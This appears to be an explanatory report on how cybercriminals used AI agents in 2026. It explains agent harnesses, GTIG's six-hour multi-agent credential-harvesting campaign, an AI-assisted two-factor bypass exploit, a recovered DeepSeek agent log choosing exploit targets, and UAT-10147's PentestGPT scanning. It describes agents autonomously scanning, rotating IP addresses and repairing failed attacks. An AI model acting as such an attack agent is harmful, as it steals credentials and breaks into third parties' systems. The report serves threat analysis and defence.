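# How Cybercriminals Used AI Agents in 2026 to Scan for Weaknesses, Fix Failed Attacks and Find Victims

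## What is an AI agent, and how does hacking for money work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, warned that attackers were moving from simple prompting of AI models to running operations through agents (Mitchell, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, 2026). The attackers include financially motivated actors, meaning people or groups that hack for money rather than for a state or a cause. In one case, attackers stole credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts and services) in under six hours.

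### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a fairly ordinary program called a harness, which sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model.

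Bolin (2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

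Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a harmless example in its developer documentation. A programmer asks an agent to fix some failing software tests, which are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures.
2. The model asks to read two files, the faulty program and its tests. The harness returns their contents.
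3. The model asks for a change to the program and then for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a sentence reporting the fix and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

The programmer's request named one file but did not specify the faulty line or the steps to take. Each step after the first depended on the result of the one before it. If a test had still failed after the edit, the model would have received that result too and could have tried a different edit. Anthropic's sample printout for a similar job shows a cost of about three US cents.

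An agent can do only what its tools allow. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists tools for reading and editing files, searching the web and running any command that the user could type into a terminal. Running commands matters most here because much security software, both defensive and offensive, runs from a terminal. The harness also controls permissions. A user can set it to ask before each command or to run most commands without asking, and criminals vary a good deal in how much they leave to the agent. When the harness blocks a tool, the model receives the refusal like any other tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

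An instruction file is a plain text file, often in markdown format, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. Claude Code loads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and it can read a similar file, AGENTS.md, that people write for other coding agents. Writing these files takes no programming skill, and anyone can copy them. Hugging Face describes "skills", reusable packages of know-how that an agent loads when a task requires them.

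An agent has short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the running text of the session, which must fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which may leave out early instructions. That is one reason to keep lasting rules in an instruction file. Long-term memory consists of notes that the harness stores outside the model and feeds back in later sessions.

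One agent can also call another to do part of a job, and a system that divides work this way is called a multi-agent framework. For both single agents and multi-agent frameworks, results depend on the harness as well as the model. According to United Nations University, which recommends judging the two together, a modest model in a good harness can be more dependable on long tasks than a strong model in a poor one. Knowing which model a criminal used therefore gives only a partial idea of what the criminal could do with it.

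### How an agent differs from a chatbot and a script

A chatbot that only answers questions cannot take actions itself. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* notes that a bot answering from a fixed prompt or its training data does not need a full harness. A person can still get a lot of work out of one by asking it for code, running the code, pasting the error message back and asking again, but they have to read, copy and type at every step.

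A script acts quickly and on its own, but it only follows steps its author wrote in advance. A script for the failing tests might run them every night and email the programmer if any fail. The author can add instructions for handling problems ("if the connection drops, wait a minute and retry"), but only for problems they foresaw. If a different kind of error occurs, the script either stops or continues regardless and produces useless results.

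Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which a language model directs the process as it goes, from "workflows", in which code written in advance determines the order of the steps. A program that sends every stolen document to a model for a summary would be a workflow, even though it uses a model. News coverage tends to call any attack that involves a model "agentic".

Agents are more flexible than fixed workflows, but they cost more to run, and a mistake at one step can cause more mistakes in later steps. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest system that does the job. A criminal with a well-understood, repetitive task has the same reasons to use a script instead of an agent.

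### From a list of addresses to a payment

Most intrusions for money pass through similar stages. The best recent figures on them come from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The review draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Its percentages cover only break-ins that Mandiant investigated, so they may not hold for small firms or for victims who never noticed a break-in.

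Many groups try to get into whatever they can reach and work out later what a victim is worth from its revenue, industry and country. When access is sold, some buyers refuse hospitals or government bodies because of the attention they attract, while others want them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes a forum user, linked to the INC ransomware operation, who in March 2024 offered 2–5% more for access to hospitals, particularly those with emergency services.

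Attackers use scanning to narrow down their targets. A scanner sends short messages to many internet addresses and records which ones answer and what software seems to be running there. The attacker looks for a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its settings) that has an exploit (code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw). The most valuable flaws allow remote code execution, which lets attackers run their own programs on someone else's computer over the network.

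Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of the 2025 cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access, came second at 11%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, down from 16% in 2024. The training organisation SANS thinks the true share is probably far higher, which is plausible because a log-in with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one.

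The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the one they want. So the intruder looks for more credentials in the computer's memory, in saved files or in the places where companies keep their program code. In several of the 2025 cases, attackers copied code repositories and then searched them for passwords and keys. Credential harvesting means collecting credentials in quantity, usually to use or sell them. Each new password may give the intruder access to another machine, and investigators call this spread through a network "lateral movement". Intruders do much of this with tools that the victim's own administrators might use. In ransomware cases, Mandiant saw commercial and legitimate tools much more often than malware.

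Criminals who hack for money usually rely on extortion. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% showed some attempt to make money, and about three quarters of those involved extortion. The criminals may encrypt the victim's files with ransomware and charge for the key, steal data and threaten to publish it on a "data leak site", or do both. Ransomware crews now also target backups so that the victim cannot simply restore its systems. Criminals can also make money by selling access to the network, redirecting payments, or stealing cryptocurrency, card details or gift cards.

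### Who does what

One group rarely has to do all of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who specialise in one service and buy the rest, often from several suppliers. Access sellers, or initial access brokers, break into networks and sell other criminals a way in. Credential thieves spread infostealers, malware that collects passwords, browser cookies, email data and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Extortion crews then carry out the rest of the attack, and many rent their ransomware from another group, which may also run the leak site. If the police shut down one supplier, others already offer the same service.

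In an attack that Mandiant investigated in 2025, three criminal groups each had a different role. Someone at the victim organisation visited a compromised website and picked up malware belonging to an access group that Mandiant and GTIG call UNC1543. ("UNC" marks a cluster of activity that they have not yet tied to a known group.) About 70 minutes later, the malware installed a tool belonging to a second group, UNC2165, which overlaps heavily with the Russian gang Evil Corp. Some 45 minutes after that, UNC2165 began working in the network by hand. It explored, took credentials, moved from machine to machine and copied out terabytes of data through ordinary cloud file-sharing tools. Finally, it destroyed the backups and released ransomware from a third group, RansomHub, which asked its customers for a $5,000 deposit and took 10% of any ransom.

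Prices and terms vary. In the older arrangement, an access seller advertises on an underground forum and waits for a buyer. In another, the extortion crew advertises for access and offers a share of the profits, typically 20–50%. One access group can also serve several crews. In another of Mandiant's cases, an access group got back into a victim's network while investigators were still cleaning up after the first ransomware attack, and it passed this second foothold to a different crew. The security team was already on alert and removed the second crew within two hours.

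The median time between first access and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the access group's malware often installs the second group's tools automatically. Those tools may then sit unused, as in the UNC2165 case, so an extortion crew may start work much later.

### Zero-days and known flaws

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. A known flaw, or n-day, is public and usually has a fix, but not everyone has installed it. A zero-day becomes an n-day on the day the fix appears. In early 2025 at least four groups probably attacked a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a widely used platform for business software, as a zero-day. SAP released a fix in April, and GTIG then saw six more groups attack systems that still lacked it.

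To use a zero-day, an attacker has to find a flaw that the product's maker has not fixed, or buy one from somebody who has found it. A known flaw already has a public description and often a published exploit, so the attacker's job is mainly to find unpatched machines before their owners patch them. Known flaws are enough for plenty of money-making crime. One group that deploys Akira, the ransomware that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, gets in through known flaws in the devices at the edge of a company's network.

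Defenders have little time in either case. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same review (Kutscher, 2026), estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average a week before the fix. However, a few flaws that attackers used long before any fix can lower this mean considerably.

### Automation before agents

Fast, large-scale hacking is much older than language models. The Morris worm of 1988 broke into thousands of computers and copied itself onward without human direction, and the Conficker worm did the same to far more machines from 2008. In *A Brief History of Scanning*, Allman, Paxson and Terrell (2007) examined twelve and a half years of records from a single site and traced the start of scanning there to the late 1990s. They described incessant scanning for vulnerable servers as "a fact of Internet life".

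Better tools followed, including ZMap, a free program for scanning the whole internet that came out in 2013. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) recounts how security companies built products around it. People were rushing to find unpatched machines long before AI agents could do the job. In *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (2014), Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman studied a year of scans using a network telescope, a block of addresses that records unsolicited traffic. They found large operations that swept across the internet, and they examined the scanning that followed newly found flaws in Linksys routers, in the encryption library OpenSSL and in NTP, which keeps computers' clocks in step.

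Those programs handle surprises badly. A worm carries a fixed set of exploits, and if a machine responds in a way the worm's author did not expect, the attempt fails and the worm moves on to the next address. One failure hardly matters when there are millions of addresses left to try. It matters more deeper inside a network, where there is one victim and each system is set up a little differently, and people have mostly carried out that part of an attack by hand. A fast or very large attack is therefore weak evidence of an agent. The 22-second transfers happened in 2025, and Mandiant judged that breaches that year were not yet the direct result of AI.

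## What did Google report about criminals and agents in September 2026?

In a clearer case of criminals using agents, an attacker got into one organisation's cloud account in the second quarter of 2026, set up a group of AI agents there and collected thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the case on 8 September in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026).

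The tracker is GTIG's regular review of how hackers misuse AI, including Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. The September edition mostly covers April to June 2026. According to the news site CyberInsider, it draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, GTIG's tracking of hacking groups, and activity Google detected on its own platforms.

These sources miss different things. Mandiant's investigators work inside a victim's systems after a break-in, so they can find files and records the attacker left there but may never see what the attacker did on other machines. Google can see requests to Gemini, including ones that never led to an attack. It can't see requests that criminals send to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker watching. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*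 (2026), the six-hour case came from Mandiant's investigators, so the evidence for it probably comes mainly from the victim's systems.

The tracker also covers threats other than criminals who run agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes many of them, including attacks on open-source software by a group known as TeamPCP, a growing trade in stolen AI accounts, and attempts to copy Google's models by sending them prompts and training another model on the answers. Some of the copying campaigns used more than 100 million prompts. In some extortion cases, criminals stole AI systems. One group took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release both unless it paid. Another took source code, prompts and secrets from an AI media generation company.

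In those extortion cases, the criminals stole AI, and the press accounts do not mention the use of agents in the thefts. The tracker therefore has less evidence about criminal agents than its title might suggest. Apart from the six-hour case, the main evidence is a server GTIG calls Recon, which held an agent system for finding targets and managing stolen secrets.

### The six-hour credential theft

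SiliconANGLE and ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* give the most detail. Put together, their accounts run as follows.

1. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, meaning the computers and storage that it rents over the internet.
2. Using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files in markdown, the attacker planned and built a multi-agent framework.
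3. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, with the instruction files as their playbooks.
4. When something went wrong, the agents fixed it while the campaign was running. They also switched between network addresses. No person had to step in for either job.
5. The agents harvested thousands of third-party credentials.

The term "AI coding chatbot" is vague. The attacker may have used a coding assistant like Codex or Claude Code, which could have run the scans itself, in principle after a single request. Alternatively, an ordinary chatbot may have written the code for the agents, which the attacker then installed and started by hand. SiliconANGLE lists the chatbot as one of the parts of the attacker's framework, and ITPro reports that the instructions enabled the AI to manage the scanning. Both descriptions fit a coding assistant better.

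Both outlets call the instruction files preconfigured, meaning they existed before the campaign started. Someone had presumably already worked out how the agents should scan and what they should take. The attacker may have written the files, copied them from another criminal or asked a model to draft them. If the files contained most of the know-how, anyone with a copy could attempt a similar campaign without understanding every step, although they would still need somewhere to run it.

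Once the agents were running, they managed what ITPro calls the vulnerability scanning pipeline. A pipeline is a chain of programs in which each one's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one program might find machines that respond and pass the list to another that checks them for a particular flaw. Criminals have long run such chains with scripts, which handle unexpected errors poorly, but these agents dealt with errors as they arose.

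This troubleshooting is the best evidence that the attacker had real agents and not just a fast script, but the press accounts do not describe any particular error that the agents fixed. The repairs could have been anything from rewriting a broken program to retrying a dropped connection, which a script can also do.

The fact that the agents changed network addresses is weaker evidence, because a script can easily do that too. Defenders often block an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) once it sends suspicious traffic, so attackers spread their traffic over many addresses. ITPro writes that the agents executed "IP rotation logic", which sounds more like following a rule than making a new decision each time.

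Because the attacker ran the scans from inside the victim's cloud, they came from a legitimate organisation's addresses and looked less suspicious to the systems that received them. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) points out that attackers who work this way also don't have to build their own infrastructure. This creates another problem for the owner of the cloud account, because anyone who traces the attack will identify them first.

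The attackers seem to have used the breached organisation mainly as a base, since the stolen credentials were "third-party" ones. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, called the operation a mass exploitation campaign, which suggests that the agents used flaws in many other organisations' systems and took credentials from those, although "third-party" could in theory mean the breached organisation's own log-ins to outside services. The only figure for the stolen credentials is "thousands", which does not show how many organisations were affected or how many of the credentials still worked. Some of the same news stories mention 23,800 stolen secrets, but that figure is for the Recon server.

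### Did agents make the first break-in?

ITPro's article first says that attackers used AI agents to compromise the cloud resource and then to run the campaign. It later says that the attacker compromised the cloud infrastructure in order to deploy the agents. Both accounts can be right only if the attacker had another, unreported set of agents.

Other accounts support the version further down, in which the break-in came first. SiliconANGLE writes that the actor "first broke into" the cloud infrastructure and then assembled the framework. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* says the attacker breached the cloud environment and deployed the agents there. Mitchell's earlier article on Google's warning also puts the break-in before the planning. The attacker almost certainly brought in the agents afterwards. None of these accounts rules out that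 the attacker had some help from AI in getting in, such as advice from a chatbot.

Accounts differ on whether the six hours include the break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours once it had compromised the cloud infrastructure. ITPro's opening sentence includes the break-in in the six hours. Infosecurity Magazine's version seems likely to be right, given the order of events in the other accounts. If so, the figure leaves out the time it took to get into the cloud account as well as the time it took to prepare the instruction files, and a criminal starting from nothing would need longer.

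It is also unclear how much time the agents saved. A fair comparison would be with a skilled person who had the same foothold and a good collection of scripts, but the press accounts give no estimate of how long that person would have taken. The agents probably saved little time on the scanning itself, because ordinary scanners were already fast. They are more likely to have saved time by building the framework and keeping it running when something broke, which would otherwise have required a programmer.

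### What Google did not make public

The attacker's identity is one of the gaps. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine attribute the six-hour campaign only to an unnamed, financially motivated actor, and SiliconANGLE adds the word "suspected", so even the motive is a judgement by the investigators. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, the group behind the attacks on open-source software. This is probably a mistake, because the other two outlets discuss TeamPCP at length in connection with those attacks but don't name it as the actor in this campaign.

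The news reports do not name the victim either, or its industry or country, and they do not identify the chatbot or the model behind it. They do not explain how the attacker got into the cloud account, which flaws the agents exploited or how many agents there were. They also give no figure for losses and do not say whether the attacker later sold the credentials, used them for extortion or lost access before doing either.

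The tracker also describes an attacker who used an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to enter a different cloud environment and then ran AI workloads at the owner's expense. That case involved stolen computing power, and the accounts present it as separate from the credential theft.

Investigators usually keep a client's name private, so the victim's anonymity is not surprising. The omission of the model's name matters more to outsiders. If the attacker used a commercial model, its safeguards failed to stop a large criminal campaign, and its maker might have been able to detect the activity or close the account. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on the victim's own machines, no company could have done either. The two possibilities call for quite different responses, and it is not clear from the public record which one is true.

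### Hultquist's assessment

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes at length from a statement Hultquist gave journalists to accompany the tracker. He said it was now safe to assume that every threat actor uses AI in some way and benefits from it. He shares the common public concern about AI finding vulnerabilities, but pointed out that attackers also use AI for other parts of their work. He expects agents to let them work faster and at a larger scale. He thinks criminals will be drawn to attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", and gave the six-hour campaign as his example.

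The statement about every threat actor is an assumption for defenders to plan by, and Hultquist did not present it as a count. It also covers any use of AI, including translating a phishing email, so it doesn't show how many criminals run agents.

His prediction about speed is plausible, given how criminals make their money. Someone who steals credentials from thousands of strangers only needs to finish before the victims notice and change their passwords, and does not need to stay hidden in any one network for weeks. A security team already on alert can remove an intruder in less than six hours, as one did in a Mandiant case from 2025. But the organisations that lost credentials to the agents probably had no warning, and each may have been a target for only a few minutes of the six hours.

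SecurityWeek's headline goes further and refers to "nation-state-level reach". The comparison comes from the idea, also reported by ITPro, that AI lets attackers work at a scale and speed usually associated with larger and richer groups. It is reasonable as a description of scale, but automation had already made it easy to attack at scale, as the internet worms of earlier decades showed. State groups also have the staff to spend months on a single well-defended target and the money to find or buy zero-days. Nothing in the accounts of the six-hour case suggests that its attacker had either.

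### The limits of the finding

GTIG's conclusions were more restrained than some of the headlines. According to Mitchell's earlier article, the research describes an incremental shift, not a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks. CyberInsider explains that in the six-hour case, GTIG's researchers were struck by how quickly, and with how little supervision, the agents could combine existing techniques. They did not see a new hacking technique. A defender who knew how to spot scanning and credential theft in 2025 would have recognised the methods but had less time to act.

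Journalists also differed on what GTIG said it had not yet seen. According to CyberInsider and Mitchell, GTIG had not seen an attacker use a fully autonomous system to exploit zero-days against real targets. CyberInsider's wording makes clear that this means a system that handles everything from finding an unknown flaw to attacking with it. eSecurity Planet made the much broader claim that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous, end-to-end attack of any kind, and SiliconANGLE's wording is similarly broad.

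The narrow version is probably closer to what GTIG wrote, since it is more specific and two journalists reported it independently. It also fits easily with the six-hour case, because none of the accounts mentions a zero-day there. The broad version only just fits that case. A person broke into the cloud account and supplied the prompt and the instructions, but the agents seem to have needed little help after that. The broad version went out of date on 16 November 2026, when Google reported what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

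Mitchell's article on live operations ends with GTIG calling "this operation" a critical evolution in attackers' methods, from passive infostealers to "offensive agentic harvesting". The article does not specify which operation GTIG meant, and a reader could easily assume it was the six-hour campaign. GTIG was probably describing the Recon server, because Infosecurity Magazine uses that phrase for it.

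An espionage case in the same tracker shows that building a working agent system could be difficult. A China-linked group used Gemini to try to design a framework for automated penetration testing (probing a system for ways in). The group wanted an agent that could observe a target, reason about what to do next and carry out early steps, such as checking which services on a machine would respond. The group did not get past trying to build the framework, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

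A criminal with a coding chatbot and some text files ran a working campaign in the same quarter that a state-linked espionage group failed to finish its framework. The criminal was not necessarily more skilled, because the group was trying to build something that could cope with unpredictable targets, which is harder than repeating a known procedure across many systems. The group was also using Google's own model, so Google could see the work and may have cut it short.

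### The earlier trackers

The September findings followed a series of similar reports. The 5 November 2025 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG)'s *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) was mainly about malware that uses AI while it runs. GTIG wrote that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that could change its behaviour partway through an attack. In a short summary published the same day, Google (2025) described malware that can write malicious scripts and alter its own code to avoid detection. Google was a little more cautious there than in the full report, describing attackers as "experimenting" with such operations.

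Malware that only uses a model to rewrite its code at a set point is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow than to an agent. In the six-hour campaign, by contrast, the agents managed a series of steps and responded to the results.

Three months later, the main finding was again about productivity. The 12 February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to work faster at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. It described some of its findings as early indicators and proofs of concept, meaning demonstrations that something can work. The new kind of malware had evidently not displaced the ordinary uses of AI, and the progression from November to September was less direct than the reports' titles might suggest.

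The 11 May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used stronger language, describing attackers as moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by GTIG team member Larsen, explains that attackers were building models into their operations instead of just consulting them as assistants. But the May edition attracted attention mainly because of a zero-day exploit.

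### The zero-day exploit from May

GTIG had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with the help of AI. It was the first such case GTIG had identified. The technology company Private DevOps describes the exploit on its blog as a Python script. It got around two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code from a phone) that many systems require after a password. The target was a widely used open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. GTIG did not name the tool.

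The exploit defeated only the second check in two-factor authentication, so an attacker still needed a valid user name and password for each system. That made it less powerful than an exploit that works without a login. It could still have been very useful to a criminal with many stolen passwords, since two-factor authentication exists largely to make stolen passwords useless. An administration tool is also a valuable target, because its users can usually change settings and run programs on the machines it manages.

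The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google wrote in its summary that its discovery "may have prevented" this. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* was less careful, stating in its headline that Google stopped the attack before it started. That may well be true, but Google's wording allows that the attack would have failed or stalled anyway, or that some of it took place unseen.

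The role of AI is also exaggerated. Larsen writes that the team believes the exploit was developed "with the assistance of AI". The Next Web calls it AI-generated in its headline, and SiliconANGLE refers to the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. Assistance could mean a model wrote nearly the whole script, or helped a capable programmer with parts of it. Finding a flaw is also a separate job from writing an exploit for it, so a criminal who used AI to write the exploit may have found the flaw without it.

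SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG sees the reduction in human involvement as the main change between May and September. The two main criminal cases illustrate this, although they are too different to make a good before-and-after comparison. In May, AI helped criminals prepare a new exploit, but the accounts do not describe agents that would have run the planned attack. In the six-hour campaign, agents ran much of an attack that relied on existing techniques. There is no public evidence that the same people were behind both. However, the methods could be combined, because the May exploit required valid credentials and the agents in the later case were collecting thousands of credentials.

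## How do agents look for weak systems and new victims?

Criminals with no particular victim in mind need a long list of possible ones. They can build it by scanning the internet for systems with a known flaw, or by testing stolen credentials to see what they give access to. Most entries on the list are worthless, and sorting them takes time. Some attackers now use AI agents for both the scanning and the sorting, although investigators have confirmed few resulting break-ins.

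### What an agent adds to a scanner

An ordinary scanner's list of addresses can include machines that aren't worth attacking. Some programs still report an old version number after their owners have installed a fix. Some flaws matter only if the owner has turned on a particular feature. A few machines are decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. An attacker can attack everything on the list or have somebody check it first.

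The security company CloudSEK describes a Russian-speaking access seller who used an older method. The seller ran a custom mass scanner over a list of F5 BIG-IP devices, which spread incoming traffic across several servers. The scanner broke into many of them, created administrator accounts and saved the final list to a file. Many of the devices belonged to universities and colleges, and others to healthcare, financial and telecommunications organisations. None of this required AI, but a person still had to read the file and work out which networks were worth entering.

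An agent that uses the scanner as one of its tools can do part of that reading. It can pick out results that look wrong, request a second check on the doubtful ones, rank the rest and choose what to scan for next, all without changes to the scanner. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns in which attackers' agents carried out intrusions with standard tools.

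The press accounts of the six-hour credential theft do not show how the agents chose among their scan results. A much better record of an agent choosing targets comes from a case unrelated to Google.

### A lone operator's agent

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the session logs of an agent that belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China. The agent ran on the DeepSeek model in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, and the hacker sent it tasks through Telegram.

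Unit 42 got the logs because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the hacker's home folder instead of a separate one, which put the hacker's scripts, target lists and session logs on the open internet.

For one session, on 7 May 2026, Unit 42 recovered an initial task from the hacker and no further instructions. The agent took these steps:

1. It started with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit and found 84 Langflow installations through FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet.
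2. A scan turned up one installation with a vulnerable version. The exploit also depended on how the owner had configured the software, and this owner's settings blocked it. The agent noted that there were few installations and that probably none of them was exploitable, and it dropped Langflow.
3. It used FOFA to compare how widely people had installed ten families of products, and it searched GitHub for popular exploits for 2026 flaws. It settled on n8n, a tool for automating office and programming tasks. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, including 25,209 in China.
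4. It took a sample of about 100 of the Chinese addresses and checked the version on roughly 40. Most did not respond, but three ran vulnerable versions.
5. The n8n exploit needed a web form that accepts files from people who have not logged in. One of the three systems had forms, but all of them required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems and found no usable form. The log ends there.

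A scanner built for the Langflow flaw would have reported one vulnerable system and stopped. This agent found out why the system was no use, gave up on Langflow and looked for a more common product, without any recorded help from the hacker.

The agent's ranking was not very good, though. Its notes show that it favoured n8n partly because the exploit had a high severity score and many "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like. It took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the exploit widely. Neither the stars nor the number of installations shows how many systems an attacker could get into. The agent noticed the login problem only when it went back to the exploit code after finding the forms. Somebody who had read the exploit's requirements first might have skipped n8n.

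Unit 42 counted attempts against more than 460 targets across the hacker's manual and agent-led work, and every confirmed success was manual. The hacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network device, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42 suggests in its summary that the agent's research led to all seven vulnerabilities in the hacker's collection, but in its detailed list it credits the agent only with the attempts on Langflow and n8n.

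Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes also seems rather generous. The agent seems to have looked at fewer than 250 addresses in this session. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 40 hours, or less with an ordinary scanner. Comparing ten product families would add some time, but probably not hundreds of hours.

Unit 42 argues more convincingly that the agent failed narrowly, since both exploits could have worked against owners with weaker settings. But the agent's job was to find such owners, and it found none.

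The hacker's motive is unclear. Unit 42 describes the hacker as an opportunist who claims to be a security researcher and who runs a service that collects news of serious flaws. Unit 42 reports no ransom demand, sale of access or link to a government. The hacker spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia, which could fit espionage, a plan to sell access or curiosity. The case is therefore poor evidence of how people who hack for money use agents, though it is still good evidence of what an agent can do in choosing targets.

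### UAT-10147 and its 170,000 addresses

The motive of UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group, is clearer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, discovered the group in early 2026 and described it that August. The group steals data and commits search engine optimisation fraud, planting malware on other people's websites to manipulate search results. Talos has moderate-to-high confidence that the group belongs to a new class of financially motivated hackers who use agents.

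Talos noticed a hacked machine communicating with one of the group's servers and found that anyone could browse the server's files. They included a list of about 170,000 web addresses, which the group had split into 17 files of about 10,000 each. Talos thinks this was meant to make the scanning more efficient. Splitting a text file takes one standard command, so the files are evidence that the group wanted to scan many sites, but not that it used an agent.

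The better evidence of agents comes from PentestGPT, an open-source program that uses a language model to probe systems for ways in. The group installed it on a server that controlled its attacks. Talos saw the group use PentestGPT to scan web servers and run suitable public exploits against them. The group broke into a website this way and gathered information about the machine behind it. The group had also installed DeepAudit, an AI tool that searches source code for flaws, but Talos did not see the group use any flaw that DeepAudit found against a victim.

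Talos describes the list of 170,000 websites and PentestGPT separately, and does not say that the group ran PentestGPT against the sites on the list.

The August post proves that the group broke into real systems. Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam, in government, universities, media, technology and gaming, but gives no total. After getting in, the group usually ran an automated script to install its malware. It used AI tools in at least one break-in, on a website it attacked with PentestGPT. Talos also found AI-written notes recording that the group's commands had run on a live web server. These few successes do not show that agents made the whole campaign possible.

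On 3 December 2026, Talos published a longer study of the same server, *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026). Chen examined 6,360 files and counted 656,857 targets, nearly four times as many as in the original list. Much of the activity was in the Asia-Pacific region. The group was particularly interested in 20,427 of the targets, or about 3%. It could have picked these out with a model's help or with a simple filter for certain countries or types of software. Chen found strong signs that AI helped create 209 of the files, but the signs for the rest were mixed or inconclusive.

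Chen found extensive scanning but more limited evidence of successful break-ins. The news site ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* lists the main successes in the group's logs:

| Software | What the group achieved |
|---|---|
| CyberPanel, a control panel for web hosting | Ran commands on 24 of 13,028 systems |
| PHP on Windows web servers | Ran its own code on 18 systems |
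| cPanel, another hosting control panel | Reached a protected management interface on 19 systems, and confirmed on six of them that it could run commands and change passwords |

These add up to 61 systems at most, compared with more than 650,000 on the group's lists. The number of victims may be higher, because the logs on one server may not cover everything the group did. Some of the 61 may have been valuable, since one hosting control panel can manage many websites. The group succeeded in about one of every 540 attempts on CyberPanel, which gives a fair idea of how much scanning this kind of crime involves.

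All three flaws in the table already had fixes. AI modified a public exploit for the cPanel attacks. The group searched for targets with conventional tools, including Masscan, a fast internet scanner, and Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA. It also tried flaws in a dozen WordPress plugins and several other common products, which gave it far more systems to attack but few confirmed successes.

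Talos's methods offer some indirect evidence of how well a model can sort scan results. The researchers had about 15 gigabytes of data from the server. They first used ordinary programs to remove duplicates, match scripts to their logs and separate confirmed events from claims the scanners had generated. This left a summary of about one megabyte, which they gave to a language model. Chen reports that the model was good at summarising what the group had attacked and explaining why attempts had failed. Its conclusions about what the group intended or might do next needed much more human checking.

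An attacker's agent has to do similar work with similar logs. If Talos's experience also applies to attackers, their agents should be better at explaining a scan result than at predicting which target is worth attacking. The comparison is loose, because guessing a hacker's intentions is different from ranking servers. But the lone operator's agent did match this pattern: it could explain each failure and still picked unpromising targets.

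### How much work does an agent save?

Checking one address by hand might take ten minutes, enough to open the site, identify its software and compare the version with a list of known flaws. At that rate, one person would need about 28,000 hours, or roughly 16 years of full-time work, to check the 170,000 addresses on UAT-10147's original list. An agent that did the same job in a few days would seem to save an enormous amount of work.

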